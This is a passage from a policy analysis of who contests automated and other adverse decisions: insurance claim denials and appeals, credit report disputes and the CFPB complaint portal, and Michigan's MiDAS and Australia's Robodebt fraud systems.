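None of the large studies of who contests denials can identify which denials AI made. Most use claims from 2017 to 2020, and surveys rely on patients, who seldom know whether AI made the decision. The findings apply to AI denials only to the extent that people face the same obstacles in contesting them as in contesting other denials.

In the largest study of patients, *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, Hoagland, Yu and Horný (2024) examined who receives denials in the first place. They followed 1,535,181 patients aged 18 to 65 who had insurance from an employer or from the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where people buy their own plans. They studied claims for seven kinds of preventive care, such as cancer screening and contraception, that the Act requires insurers to cover at no charge to the patient. Insurers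 denied 2.11% of claims for patients with household incomes below $30,000 and 1.02% for those with incomes of $100,000 or more. After adjustment for the type of service, the area and the insurer, the poorest group still had 43% higher odds of a denial.

This comparison is more informative than most comparisons of denial rates because it covers preventive care, which by law should be free. A denial is therefore often a sign that somebody made a mistake, whether or not the patient appeals. Some of the denials were correct, for example when a patient's coverage had lapsed. In many other cases the mistake would have been the doctor's, since billing errors accounted for more than a third of the denials. But the income gap was larger for denials in which the insurer decided that the plan did not cover the service (53% higher odds for the poorest group) than for billing errors (16%). So poorer patients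 probably receive more wrong denials of preventive care, although the study doesn't show how many more.

Doctors resubmitted only 32.4% of the denied claims. The typical unpaid amount was $412 for low-income patients and $365 for high-income ones, though doctors may have written some of this off. Both amounts are below $600, the point at which a 12-hour challenge became worthwhile for the first-time claimant in the earlier example.

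The same three researchers then studied what happened after a denial. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* describes their 2025 study of 51,299 denied claims from privately insured adults between 2017 and 2019. Denials for patients with household incomes above $50,000 were more likely to be contested, and the challenges were more likely to succeed. Poorer patients also received more denials of preventive care.

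Education made no difference to patients' chances of contesting a denial or of winning. In the earlier study, too, the gap between patients with a high school education or less and those with the most education disappeared after adjustment. This counts against the idea that people fail to contest because they can't understand the letter or the rules, since more schooling should help with both. Horný suggests instead that people on low incomes have less freedom at work to spend hours on the phone, and wants insurers to accept challenges through an online form at any hour.

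Another possibility is that the provider, rather than the patient, often contests the denial. The data do not show which of them acted. Horný says the team first imagined a patient calling her insurer, then realised that a doctor or hospital has its own reasons to pursue the money. If a billing office contests the denial, the patient's education should matter little, and her income would matter because it affects the kind of provider she can see.

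Patients from historically marginalised racial and ethnic groups were generally less likely to have a denial contested but more likely to win when one was. The researchers think that some may have contested only denials that were plainly wrong. If so, the higher win rate suggests that too few of their denials were contested. Black and Hispanic patients who won also got a smaller average reduction in what they owed than white patients who won.

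Surveys can record what patients did themselves. The health policy researcher Miranda Yaver surveyed 1,340 American adults about denials for *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024) and interviewed 110 patients, doctors and former insurance executives. Less affluent people were significantly less likely to appeal, as were people who underestimated how often appeals succeed. The second finding suggests that telling patients the odds, which is cheap, might help a little. Among patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, Black patients were significantly less likely to win, whereas minority patients in the private-insurance study won more often. The two studies covered different kinds of insurance and used different methods, so these results don't necessarily conflict, but neither supports a general rule about race and winning.

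The Commonwealth Fund's survey, published in June 2026, is more recent and larger. Of 4,589 privately insured adults under 65, 21% said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care that a doctor had recommended for them or a family member. Only about half of those people appealed. Many of the rest thought an appeal would make no difference, doubted that they had a right to one, or did not know whom to contact. Some people in the accompanying focus groups gave up because they feared a bad credit record. Oscar, a man in his 30s whose insurer refused to pay for lab tests, paid the bill because he worried about how an unpaid debt would affect him.

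Poorer people contest denials less often in both the claims data and Yaver's survey, but neither source shows how much of the gap comes from patients' own time and beliefs and how much from their doctors' offices.

### The billing office as checker

When an insurer refuses to pay for an operation that has already happened, the hospital could try to collect from the patient, but Horný says it is much easier to get the money from one big company than to chase many small amounts from individuals. The hospital also has the medical records, knows the billing codes and deals with the same insurers every week. In Galanter's terms, its billing office is a repeat player, and the patient benefits from its experience without paying for it directly.

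Contesting a denial is expensive even for such an office. Weinreb and Landon cite a study in which appeals cost roughly half of the revenue that insurers had denied. If an appeal costs half of what it could recover, it makes financial sense only when the chance of winning is above 50%. Prior authorization also takes staff. The Iowa Clinic, a doctor-owned group, has about 30 employees working on it, according to *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026).

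Safety-net providers, who treat the most low-income patients, can least afford this. They did worse than other providers in the earlier comparison of billing for doctors' services, and the gap in overturn rates was wider for hospital stays. Insurers denied 18.3% of safety-net hospitals' billing, and the hospitals got 64.0% of that overturned, leaving 6.6% finally denied. Insurers denied 14.7% of other hospitals' billing, and those hospitals got 70.7% of that overturned, leaving 4.3%. If safety-net hospitals had matched the others' overturn rate, about 5.4% of their billing would have been finally denied, so roughly half of the gap in final denials arose after the initial denial.

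Weinreb and Landon describe how this could become self-reinforcing. A hospital with thin margins can't invest in its billing office, so it makes more coding errors and gets fewer denials overturned, and the lost revenue leaves it with even less to invest. The hospital may also have too little bargaining power to negotiate generous appeal deadlines or an exemption from prior authorization for its doctors.

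The outpatient results don't fit this explanation. Safety-net hospitals overturned 57.8% of their outpatient denials, compared with 50.9% for other hospitals, and ended with 5.6% of their outpatient billing denied, compared with 6.3%. Weinreb and Landon identified safety-net hospitals the same way in both comparisons, so these are largely the same hospitals that did worse on inpatient stays. If their billing offices were simply weaker, they should have done worse on outpatient care too. Differences in the mix of insurers don't explain the pattern either, because adjusting for them barely changed the hospital figures.

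A billing office works for the provider, and its interests can differ from the patient's. Some people in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups said their provider had threatened to send the bill to a debt collector while they were still appealing. A provider also has less reason to fight a denial if the patient has already paid, or if the provider has not yet provided the care. This weaker incentive may partly explain why patients and doctors appeal so few prior authorization denials.

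### How often appeals happen and succeed

The type of insurance made a large difference in Weinreb and Landon's data, which cover 234 million claims from 2019. The percentages are shares of claim value.

| Type of care | Insurance | Initially denied | Overturned | Finally denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' services | Commercial | 7.8% | 46.4% | 4.2% |
| | Medicaid | 15.1% | 51.1% | 7.4% |
| | Medicare Advantage | 10.5% | 60.8% | 4.1% |
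| Hospital stays | Commercial | 14.9% | 72.8% | 4.1% |
| | Medicaid | 14.4% | 65.1% | 5.0% |
| | Medicare Advantage | 20.0% | 58.5% | 8.3% |

Medicaid, which had the poorest patients, finally denied the highest share of doctors' billing. Medicare Advantage, which serves older people at all income levels, denied the highest share of billing for hospital stays. Commercial insurance, which includes employer and marketplace plans, denied relatively low shares of both. The data leave out care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation, which is the kind of care nH Predict deals with.

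The overturn rates in the table look very different from the one-in-ten figure for Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials in 2023. One reason is that Weinreb and Landon count it as an appeal when a clerk corrects a code and resubmits the bill. Another is probably that most of the claims in the table were for care already provided, so billing offices had a reason to keep trying to get paid.

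More recent figures come from a federal rule that made insurers disclose their prior authorization decisions for 2025. According to a Bloomberg analysis reported by Potter, five large companies (Aetna, Centene, Elevance, Humana and UnitedHealth) denied more than 10% of standard requests in most of their Medicare, Medicaid and marketplace plans. Patients who appealed won about half the time, and in some plans nine times out of ten. Centene had both the highest denial rate among the Medicare plans and the highest reversal rate. The 2023 win rate of more than 80% was for Medicare Advantage alone, so these figures don't show that win rates have fallen.

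The law requires employer plans to file similar reports on denials and appeals, but the government has enforced this only for plans on the 30 marketplaces it operates, according to the Commonwealth Fund. The main evidence on employer plans therefore comes from patients' memories. In the Fund's survey, which covers employer and individual plans together, 30% of people who challenged a prior authorization denial got the recommended care approved, and another quarter got a different type of care approved. Of those who challenged a claim denial, 33% had their bill reduced or cancelled.

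Privately insured people may not be four times as likely as Medicare Advantage members to contest the same denial, although the appeal rate was about half in this survey and 12% in Medicare Advantage. People tend to remember denials that caused them trouble, and may forget small ones or never hear about them. Response rates were also low, at 14.4% for people contacted by post and 1.5% for those on prepaid mobile phones, so respondents may not be typical.

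### The case for denying

Insurers argue that they also do some checking. Medical treatment is often a credence good, and a doctor paid for each procedure has a reason to recommend too many. An insurer employs clinicians who can judge whether the patient needs the treatment, and it has a financial reason to object. By this argument, a denial can spare the patient a useless operation and keep premiums down for everyone else.

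There is some evidence that wasteful care is a real problem. CMS cites an estimate that waste accounts for about 25% of American health spending, and Weinreb and Landon note that the use of care in traditional Medicare has long varied widely from place to place, with persistent concerns about overuse and fraud. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, says that most prior authorization requests take less than a day. The industry puts the savings from prior authorization at as much as $100 billion a year, although this is its own figure and doesn't measure how much of the avoided care was useless. Yaver thinks WISeR has gone badly, but accepts in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden* (AcademyHealth and Yaver, 2026) that paying a fee for each service can encourage unnecessary treatment.

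If denials mostly stop useless care, a low appeal rate is partly good news, since doctors who know a request was weak won't appeal. The denials that insurers reverse are harder to explain this way. But the 50% win rate doesn't show that at least half of the refused care was medically necessary, as Potter infers, because people choose which denials to contest and many appeals aren't about medicine. At Duly Health and Care, a medical group in Illinois, about 60% of the appeals it won involved administrative problems such as missing records.

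Those paperwork denials are hard to defend as a check on wasteful medicine, because the insurer pays for the same treatment once it receives the missing record. Some may discourage fraud or careless billing. But a clinic with 30 people working on authorizations will find the record, while a clinic without that staff may not.

Insurers have promised to require fewer approvals. UnitedHealthcare says it is cutting its authorization volume by 30% from October 2026, and AHIP says its members have dropped the requirement for 11% of services. CMS planned an exemption from WISeR, starting in July, for doctors who get approval at least 90% of the time. The exemption would save work for careful doctors, but an approval rate also depends on how well an office handles its paperwork. If safety-net clinics have more requests refused because of paperwork, fewer of their doctors will qualify, and the clinics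 will have to keep paying for authorizations that better-staffed clinics can skip.

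## Disputes over credit reports and scores

A borrower with a mistake in her credit report usually has no ally with its own reasons to contest it, as a patient has in the hospital when an insurer refuses to pay. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three big American credit bureaus, keep records of how people pay their debts and sell reports on them to lenders and other businesses. The people in the records aren't the paying customers and can't opt out, but they can dispute mistakes for free, and many do.

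Rebecca Sheppard's credit report listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. ProPublica reports that her credit score fell by about 85 points, which put the more accessible home she wanted to share with her disabled father out of reach. Even though she is an accountant in Colorado and the loan's account manager had confirmed that she did not owe the money, she still could not get the loan removed after nearly a year of trying. A wrong entry like this harms an applicant whether the lender uses AI or a simple points table, so evidence about ordinary credit disputes applies to both.

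### From the borrower to the lender and back

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a borrower can send a dispute to a credit bureau or to the company that supplied the information, usually a lender or a debt collector. The law calls that company a furnisher. A bureau that receives a dispute passes it to the furnisher, which checks its own records and reports back. The bureau then corrects the entry, deletes it or leaves it alone. The investigation generally has to finish within 30 days.

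This can fix a mistake made as information passed from the furnisher to the bureau. It works badly when the furnisher's own records are wrong, because checking those records only confirms the mistake. The bureau did not make the loan, so it has little of its own to compare with what the borrower sends. In a comment to regulators, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents people on low incomes, likens the bureaus to "a judge who always rules for the defendant" (NCLC, 2026).

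Sheppard disputed the loan twice with the bureaus. In June 2025 she complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees them. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, and none addressed her documents. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail, enclosing the account manager's letter. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it did not believe the request came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026. TransUnion would not discuss her case but told ProPublica that it cannot change a furnisher's information without sufficient documents and clear instructions from the consumer.

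Her disputes with the bureaus mattered for the lawsuit. NCLC explains that a consumer can sue a bureau or furnisher that fails to reasonably investigate a dispute, but that a complaint to the CFPB does not create a similar right.

### The data, the model and the reasons for a refusal

Consumers have the right to dispute whether the information in their file is accurate and complete, but not how a scoring model uses it. If a file correctly lists a consumer's six credit cards and the model penalises her too heavily for them, the bureau has nothing to correct. Mary Louis, the tenant whose score left out her record of paying rent, had a similar problem.

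Scoring systems can also malfunction. For three weeks in 2022, a coding error led Equifax to send lenders wrong scores. A consumer who checked her credit report against her bank statements could have found every entry correct even if lenders had received a wrong score. In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to end a class action over the error, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*.

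A refused borrower has a right to reasons, mainly under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her complete application. If it refuses her, it must give the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.

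But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The commentary also suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it lets the lender choose among methods for selecting them. One method compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and another compares her with all applicants. The choice can matter, as these invented scores show:

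| | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 28 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 30 | 45 |

The applicant falls furthest short on length of residence when compared with people who just passed (15 points, against 10 for debts), but on debts when compared with all applicants (25 points, against 18 for length of residence). A lender whose model uses two factors would list both, but one whose model has hundreds of inputs must leave most off the list. Two lawful methods could then point her towards different things to check or improve.

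If the lender relied on a credit report, she also gets the credit score the lender used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act notice states that she can get a free copy of her report, and that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. None of this includes how much better her data would have had to be to change the decision. EU judges have suggested that this might form part of an adequate explanation.

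The same duties apply to a lender that uses AI. According to Venable (2023), the CFPB stated in a 2022 circular that they hold even for "black-box" models that the lender may not understand well. In a second circular, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the agency warned lenders that picking a reason from the government's sample checklist is enough only if the reason is specific and a principal one. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

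The withdrawals did not repeal the regulation that the circulars interpreted. Under a note to its sample forms, a lender still cannot comply by ticking the closest reason on the list if that was not the factor it used. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms that the agency left the notice rules unchanged when it rewrote other parts of the regulation in April 2026. As of late 2026, a lender using AI must still give specific and accurate reasons, but it no longer has the agency's guidance on what that means for a model that is hard to interpret.

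The rewrite of Regulation B made it harder to challenge a model. Until it took effect on 21 July 2026, borrowers could use the regulation to challenge a lending practice that disadvantaged a racial or other protected group without a good business reason, even if the lender did not intend it. The new version does not allow such claims. Borrowers can still bring them over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some state laws. A pending federal lawsuit seeks to strike down the new rule.

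### How often reports are wrong

The best measurement of errors in credit reports still comes from a study that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in 2012, in which a nationally representative sample of people reviewed their reports from all three bureaus. According to *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports* (Sandler 2021), a study for the CFPB, 26% of them alleged at least one potentially material error. About 5% had errors whose correction would have moved them into a higher score tier, probably giving them a cheaper car loan. The FTC study verified errors for about one in five people, according to NCLC, which puts this at over 40 million Americans.

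The insurance evidence has no comparable measure of errors that is independent of who complains.

An industry-funded study in 2011 found somewhat lower error rates with a similar method, but the FTC thought the study's design had probably discouraged disputes. A 2021 survey by the magazine publisher Consumer Reports found that 11% of participants had errors in their account information. Sandler thinks this figure is too low because the sample overrepresented groups that tend to have fewer errors. The publisher's 2024 survey reported that more than a quarter of people had found serious mistakes. The two surveys counted different kinds of error, so they don't show whether credit reports have become more or less accurate since 2012.

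### Who disputes

Sandler used about five million anonymised credit records from one bureau. When a borrower disputes an account, the furnisher must report the dispute, which leaves a flag in the record. The table gives the percentage of accounts opened between 2012 and 2019 that had such a flag by the end of 2019, broken down by the majority group in the borrower's neighbourhood.

| Majority group | Car loans | Student loans | Credit cards | Store cards |
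|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.8% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Black | 2.8% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| Hispanic | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Asian | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0.6% |

Flags on car loans were three and a half times as common in majority Black areas as in majority white ones. The gap shrank somewhat when Sandler compared borrowers of similar age and credit score in areas with similar incomes. People with flags on their car loans, student loans or store cards were about twice as likely as other borrowers to have had a low credit score when they opened the account. The CFPB had earlier found that residents of majority Black areas filed the most complaints per person with the agency, mostly about credit reporting.

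When contesting is free and needs only a letter or an online form, less well-off people do it more often than others. This counts against the simple claim that they don't contest.

People in majority Black areas may still leave more of their errors uncorrected. If their car loans were three and a half times as likely to contain a mistake as those in white areas, they would be disputing the same share of mistakes, and if mistakes were five times as common, they would be disputing a smaller share. Sandler's data contain no independent count of errors. They also miss some disputes, because the records are quarterly snapshots and a dispute flag can be added and removed between two of them. A group whose disputes take longer to resolve will therefore seem to dispute more.

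Sandler suggests that people with low scores might also dispute more because lenders refuse them more often. Each refusal based on a credit report brings a notice and the right to a free copy of the report. Someone who never gets refused may go years without looking, and pay a slightly higher interest rate because of a mistake she doesn't know about. The notice therefore gives people a reason to check for errors, a step that is easy to miss in other settings. But it comes late. Disputed accounts had been on people's reports for over two years on average before the dispute flag appeared, although some of the mistakes may have arisen only shortly before.

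We also don't know how often the borrowers were right. Credit scores rose by an average of 3 to 13 points after a flag appeared, depending on the type of account, but one borrower in ten had a score that fell by 30 points or more. Between a fifth and two fifths of the disputed accounts were listed as behind on payments just before the dispute. Some of those borrowers had presumably paid on time, and others may have been trying to remove an accurate record.

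### Half a minute per item

In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million items, according to ProPublica. That is about 222,000 items per worker, or 32 seconds per item if each worker spent 2,000 hours that year on disputes alone. Difficult cases could get more time, since software can settle easy ones and a single dispute can cover many items. But reading a letter from a loan's account manager and asking the furnisher about it takes much more than half a minute. TransUnion says it has since hired more people, but would not say how many.

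A bureau has little commercial reason to spend more. Its customers are lenders, who are no more likely than SafeRent's landlords to notice a mistaken refusal. Chi Chi Wu of NCLC told ProPublica that only a lawsuit or a regulator makes the bureaus put in any effort.

The bureaus' records of past disputes are poor evidence that they investigate carefully. CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that only Equifax had recorded any errors by furnishers. The other two bureaus receive millions of complaints, so they are probably either not looking for these errors or not writing them down. The report also found near-identical replies that bureaus had sent to consumers more than 1,000 times, though standard replies are reasonable for standard problems.

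### The complaint portal

Borrowers could use the CFPB's online portal to put pressure on a credit bureau. The agency forwards a complaint to the company, which has up to 60 days to give a final response and chooses a category for it. "Closed with non-monetary relief" usually means the bureau says it changed something in the file. "Closed with explanation" normally means it changed nothing but gave its reasons. An "administrative response" means the company returned the complaint without addressing its substance, for example because it suspected fraud. The CFPB does not rule on who is right, so the portal's effectiveness depends on what companies think the agency might do if they ignore complaints.

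For a few years, pressure from the CFPB seemed to work. In 2022 the agency published a critical report on the credit bureaus, along with guidance on what it called shoddy investigations. By the end of the Biden administration, the share of complaints that ended in relief was about ten times as high as in 2020. Then, in February 2025, new leadership stopped nearly all of the agency's work and began dropping enforcement cases. In May the agency withdrew its guidance on investigating disputes, although the legal duty to investigate remains.

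ProPublica analysed the complaint data up to February 2026 and found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began falling in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax's rate mostly held up. Just before the change of administration, Equifax had paid $15 million and accepted a consent order, which legally bound it to improve its handling of disputes and remain compliant for five years. The agency authorised a comparable case against TransUnion in July 2024 but did not file it, according to ProPublica.

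The credit bureaus told ProPublica that many complaints are illegitimate, and that a large number come from credit repair organisations, which charge customers to challenge negative entries. Experian says it investigates every legitimate complaint. TransUnion says third-party complaints that lack enough documentation now go to an internal team.

The CFPB's new leadership largely agrees. In a June 2026 statement, the agency blamed the growth in complaints on credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that act for consumers. Its portal received just over 150,000 complaints about credit reporting in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. The agency also said that the three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024, and that companies had been using different definitions of relief.

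### Weighing the two accounts

The rise in complaints closed with relief, from 1.3 to 2.1 million, is compatible with ProPublica's findings because total complaints grew even faster. The portal received about 2.5 million complaints about the three bureaus in 2024 and, according to CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), 5.1 million in 2025. The share closed with relief therefore fell from about 52% to about 41%. If the complaints were split evenly among the bureaus, Experian gave relief in roughly 160,000 cases in 2024 and fewer than 17,000 in 2025, so the whole increase came from the other two.

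The different definitions could explain why one bureau's relief rate is always lower than another's, but not a sudden fall at one bureau, unless it changed its definition at the time. Mislabeling could still account for some of the fall, since the CFPB found that when companies chose the wrong category, the most common error was recording an "explanation" when the consumer had received relief. Experian did not answer ProPublica's specific questions about the decline.

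An increase in invalid complaints could lower a bureau's relief rate even if the bureau treated valid complaints as before. If 20 of 100 complaints deserve relief and get it, adding 100 invalid complaints lowers the rate from 20% to 10%. Complaints about the bureaus roughly doubled in 2025, so this could account for a fall of about half, like TransUnion's. Experian's rate fell from nearly 20% to under 1%, and complaints would have had to grow about twentyfold to explain that fall in the same way.

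Equifax also received many complaints in 2025, and its relief rate did not collapse. The CFPB's form lets a person complain about up to four companies at once, so the three bureaus often receive the same complaint. When one Texan complained to all three about a fraudulent account, Equifax gave relief, but TransUnion and Experian did not.

Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected the consumer of fraud, and one bureau, which the CFPB does not name, returned more than 90% of them. If fraudsters were targeting all three bureaus, the other two either missed nearly all of the fraud or used a stricter test for it. The agency's December 2025 report does note that Experian was using administrative responses more and giving less relief.

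This evidence supports ProPublica's view that the bureaus' conduct changed. The role of enforcement is less certain, because the comparison involves only three companies and the consent order did not specifically mention complaints made through the portal. Experian was also facing a CFPB lawsuit over its handling of disputes, which should have given it a reason to be careful. But the CFPB was dropping other cases, so Experian may have expected it not to pursue this one.

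There is also evidence of abuse. Complaints about credit reporting have grown nearly fortyfold since 2019, and nothing suggests that errors have. NCLC replies that only about 3% of such complaints in 2024 were flagged as possibly coming from an unauthorised third party. But that figure leaves out complaints nobody flagged, and a firm that files in its customer's name is hard to detect. NCLC's better argument is that tens of millions of people have errors in their reports. If everyone who complained in 2025 complained once about each of the three bureaus, the 5.1 million complaints came from 1.7 million people, equal to about 4% of the 40 million people with a verified error in 2012, so the total is small enough that the complaints could all be genuine. The CFPB does not estimate how many complaints AI tools wrote or how many of those were baseless.

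A high relief rate isn't proof of accuracy either. If a bureau deletes a true record of missed payments because that is cheaper than investigating, it can report the deletion as relief. Deletions can also hurt borrowers. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, says his mortgage history vanished from his file after ten years of payments. Lenders then told him he didn't have enough years of credit, and he could not refinance his home or car.

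### Why cheap complaints lead to filters

The rule for deciding whether to contest, s × L > c, does not depend on whether the output is wrong. Removing an accurate record of a missed payment can be worth as much to a borrower as removing a false one. When a dispute takes hours of work, many people who know the record is right don't file one because the chance of success is low. Once a credit repair firm or an AI tool can write and send a dispute for almost nothing, filing is worthwhile even if the chance of success is small.

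The bureau faces a similar calculation. Suppose a proper investigation costs it $10, and ignoring a genuine error costs it $50 on average in fines and lawsuits. It should then investigate if at least a fifth of disputes are genuine. With 100 genuine disputes and 100 baseless ones, it investigates them all. If 900 more baseless disputes arrive, the genuine share falls to 9%. Each investigation now avoids only $4.55 of expected cost, so the bureau stops investigating, even for the 100 people with genuine disputes, whose cases haven't changed.

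Weaker enforcement has the same effect. If the expected penalty falls from $50 to $15, the bureau stops investigating even before the flood, because half of $15 is less than $10. An expected penalty of $150 would make it worth investigating all 1,100 disputes. In 2025 the flood grew while the threat of penalties shrank, so the bureaus' account and ProPublica's are hard to separate, and both can be partly right.

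Bureaus that don't want to investigate every dispute can look for an easy way to sort them, and so can the CFPB, which runs the complaint portal. In January 2026 the bureaus' trade association asked the CFPB for several restrictions. About a week later the agency added three warning pages to its form, where people must confirm that they have already disputed the problem with the bureau and waited 45 days. By June, when PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) covered the changes, users creating an account also had to verify an email address and mobile phone number. The agency was planning to check postal addresses and exploring a way for bureaus to send back complaints from people who had not disputed first.

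The CFPB argues that abuse of the portal delays help for people with real problems, and that under the Fair Credit Reporting Act disputes go to the bureaus first. NCLC answers that no law requires consumers to file a dispute before complaining to the agency. It also estimates that the official warnings take up 300,000 hours of consumers' time a year, though that is only three minutes per complaint. The more serious harm is that some people may give up after reading that they might not be allowed to complain.

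A good filter is easy to pass for someone with a genuine error and hard for everyone else. The 45-day wait does nearly the opposite, because software can send the first dispute, store the date and follow up on day 46, while a person about to buy a house may lose it while waiting. A limit on complaints per phone number would do more to stop bulk filing, but it would also block people who share a phone.

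### Who gets filtered out

The most doubtful filter relies on the bureaus' own records. About 90% of people who complain about an error or a failed investigation report that they have already disputed it with the bureau. In mid-2025 Equifax confirmed this for around 37% of them and TransUnion for around 30%, while Experian's figure was usually higher than the consumers' own. The difference more likely comes from how the bureaus keep or search their records than from consumers' honesty or accuracy, since consumers use the same form to complain about all three. If bureaus could return every complaint for which they found no earlier dispute, TransUnion could return most of these complaints.

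Some people cannot dispute first because a dispute would not address their problem. In 2024, 30% of credit reporting complaints concerned improper use of a report, such as a company viewing it without permission. In 2025, nearly 16,000 complaints came from people who had trouble submitting a dispute or getting information about one by phone.

Other filters do the most harm to people with little money. According to figures NCLC cites, 22% of households, and 46% of very low-income ones, have no home broadband. The industry has also asked for a cap on complaints per internet address. People without broadband may complain from a library or a legal aid office, where they share an address with others, so the cap would make them look like a credit repair firm. A victim of identity theft may need to dispute dozens of accounts, which also looks like bulk filing. Requests for identification cause problems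 for people who have moved. In one court case that NCLC describes, TransUnion refused to block fraudulent entries for a woman because of a small discrepancy in her address, although she had sent her Social Security card, a state learner's permit and a utility bill.

When credit bureaus filter out disputes they think involve a third party, they also block legitimate help. A credit repair firm, like a claims office, could make it worthwhile to contest small errors. Some firms instead charge people on the promise of removing accurate information, and bureaus have good reason to resist those firms. But legal aid offices, credit counsellors and adult children of elderly borrowers also write on behalf of others. The CFPB's 2022 report criticised the bureaus for using "speculative criteria" to decide that a third party was involved, and a House subcommittee also found their methods too broad. The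 agency's present leadership says it is working on guidance for family members and other authorised representatives.

None of these figures measures how many people with real errors the filters have turned away, or what those people earn. Sheppard's case shows that a professional with good documents can also fail. Her next option was to sue, which depends much more on finding a lawyer. Federal consumer protection suits reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit reporting disputes, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*.

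Publicity can help people who don't sue. After ProPublica contacted Wells Fargo, which serviced Abdul-Bey's mortgage, the bank apologised to him and promised to investigate. Reporters used to find such cases in the CFPB's public database, where consumers could choose to publish accounts of their complaints in their own words. The agency stopped publishing new accounts on 14 August 2026, according to Orrick's *CFPB ceases publication of complaint narratives and visualizations* (2026). It said they are unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and harm companies' reputations. The accounts were a poor basis for estimating how often bureaus make mistakes, but Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, describes their use in spotting problems that might affect many people and then investigating them. The old accounts remain in an online archive, but reporters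 can no longer use the database to read what people write about the new filters.

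## Automated benefit and fraud decisions by governments

A government that thinks it has overpaid someone can often take the money from their next benefit payment or tax refund before they have contested the debt. Michigan's MiDAS system, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch campaign against childcare benefit fraud all pursued large numbers of people who had done nothing wrong. All three have ended, and none relied on today's kind of AI. MiDAS and Robodebt mostly applied fixed rules. In the Netherlands, software helped officials choose which families to investigate, but a harsh repayment rule caused much of the harm. Michigan and Australia later reviewed whole sets of decisions, including those nobody had appealed, so we can see the errors that appeals did not correct.

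### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide by itself whether people had cheated to get benefits. One of its rules, which Bridge Michigan calls "income spreading", treated occasional earnings as steady income. Someone who worked for three weeks and then lost her job could seem to have hidden wages while on benefits. The system also looked back six years, so some accusations concerned claims from 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

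The automatic findings stopped in August 2015, and the agency later reviewed every fraud case from those two years. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 62,784 cases, which involved 49,910 people. The better-known error rate of 93% applies to findings that no human had checked. An honest claimant could be cleared of fraud and still owe money, because the State of Michigan looked first at whether it had overpaid her and then at whether she had tried to commit fraud.

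In the insurance evidence, a high win rate on appeal was little guide to the denials that nobody contested. The Michigan review offers a rare chance to estimate how many uncontested findings were wrong. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. If people contested half of all the findings and won 92% of the time, 78% of the uncontested findings must also have been wrong for the overall error rate to be 85%. If people contested fewer than half, that figure would be higher. The two rates come from different reviewers, who may have applied different standards, but it seems very likely that most people who didn't appeal had a good case.

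Many of the people the agency accused never had a fair chance to appeal. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified them, so they missed the deadline. Those who did appeal joined a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. In *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (FOX 17, 2016), one person who travelled to hearings said that claimants took time off work to attend, only to find that the judge was dismissing the case.

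The United Auto Workers union, a nonprofit law centre and several of the accused sued the state in federal court. Under a settlement in early 2017, the state had to review every computer-generated fraud case, give people notice and let them respond before it collected any money. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) put the number of potential fraud cases at more than 50,000.

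A separate class action for damages, filed in 2015, did not get final approval for its $20 million settlement until January 2024. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the settlement covered only about 8,100 of the roughly 40,000 people the system had accused, because Michigan's Supreme Court had limited who could sue based on when the harm occurred. The others could have their fraud findings reversed but had no share in the damages.

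### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia made much the same mistake nationally. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government divided a benefit recipient's income from tax records evenly into fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported for each one. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, honestly reporting no income. The calculation gave her A$500 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$500 each time she claimed. If she couldn't explain the difference, the government decided she owed it money.

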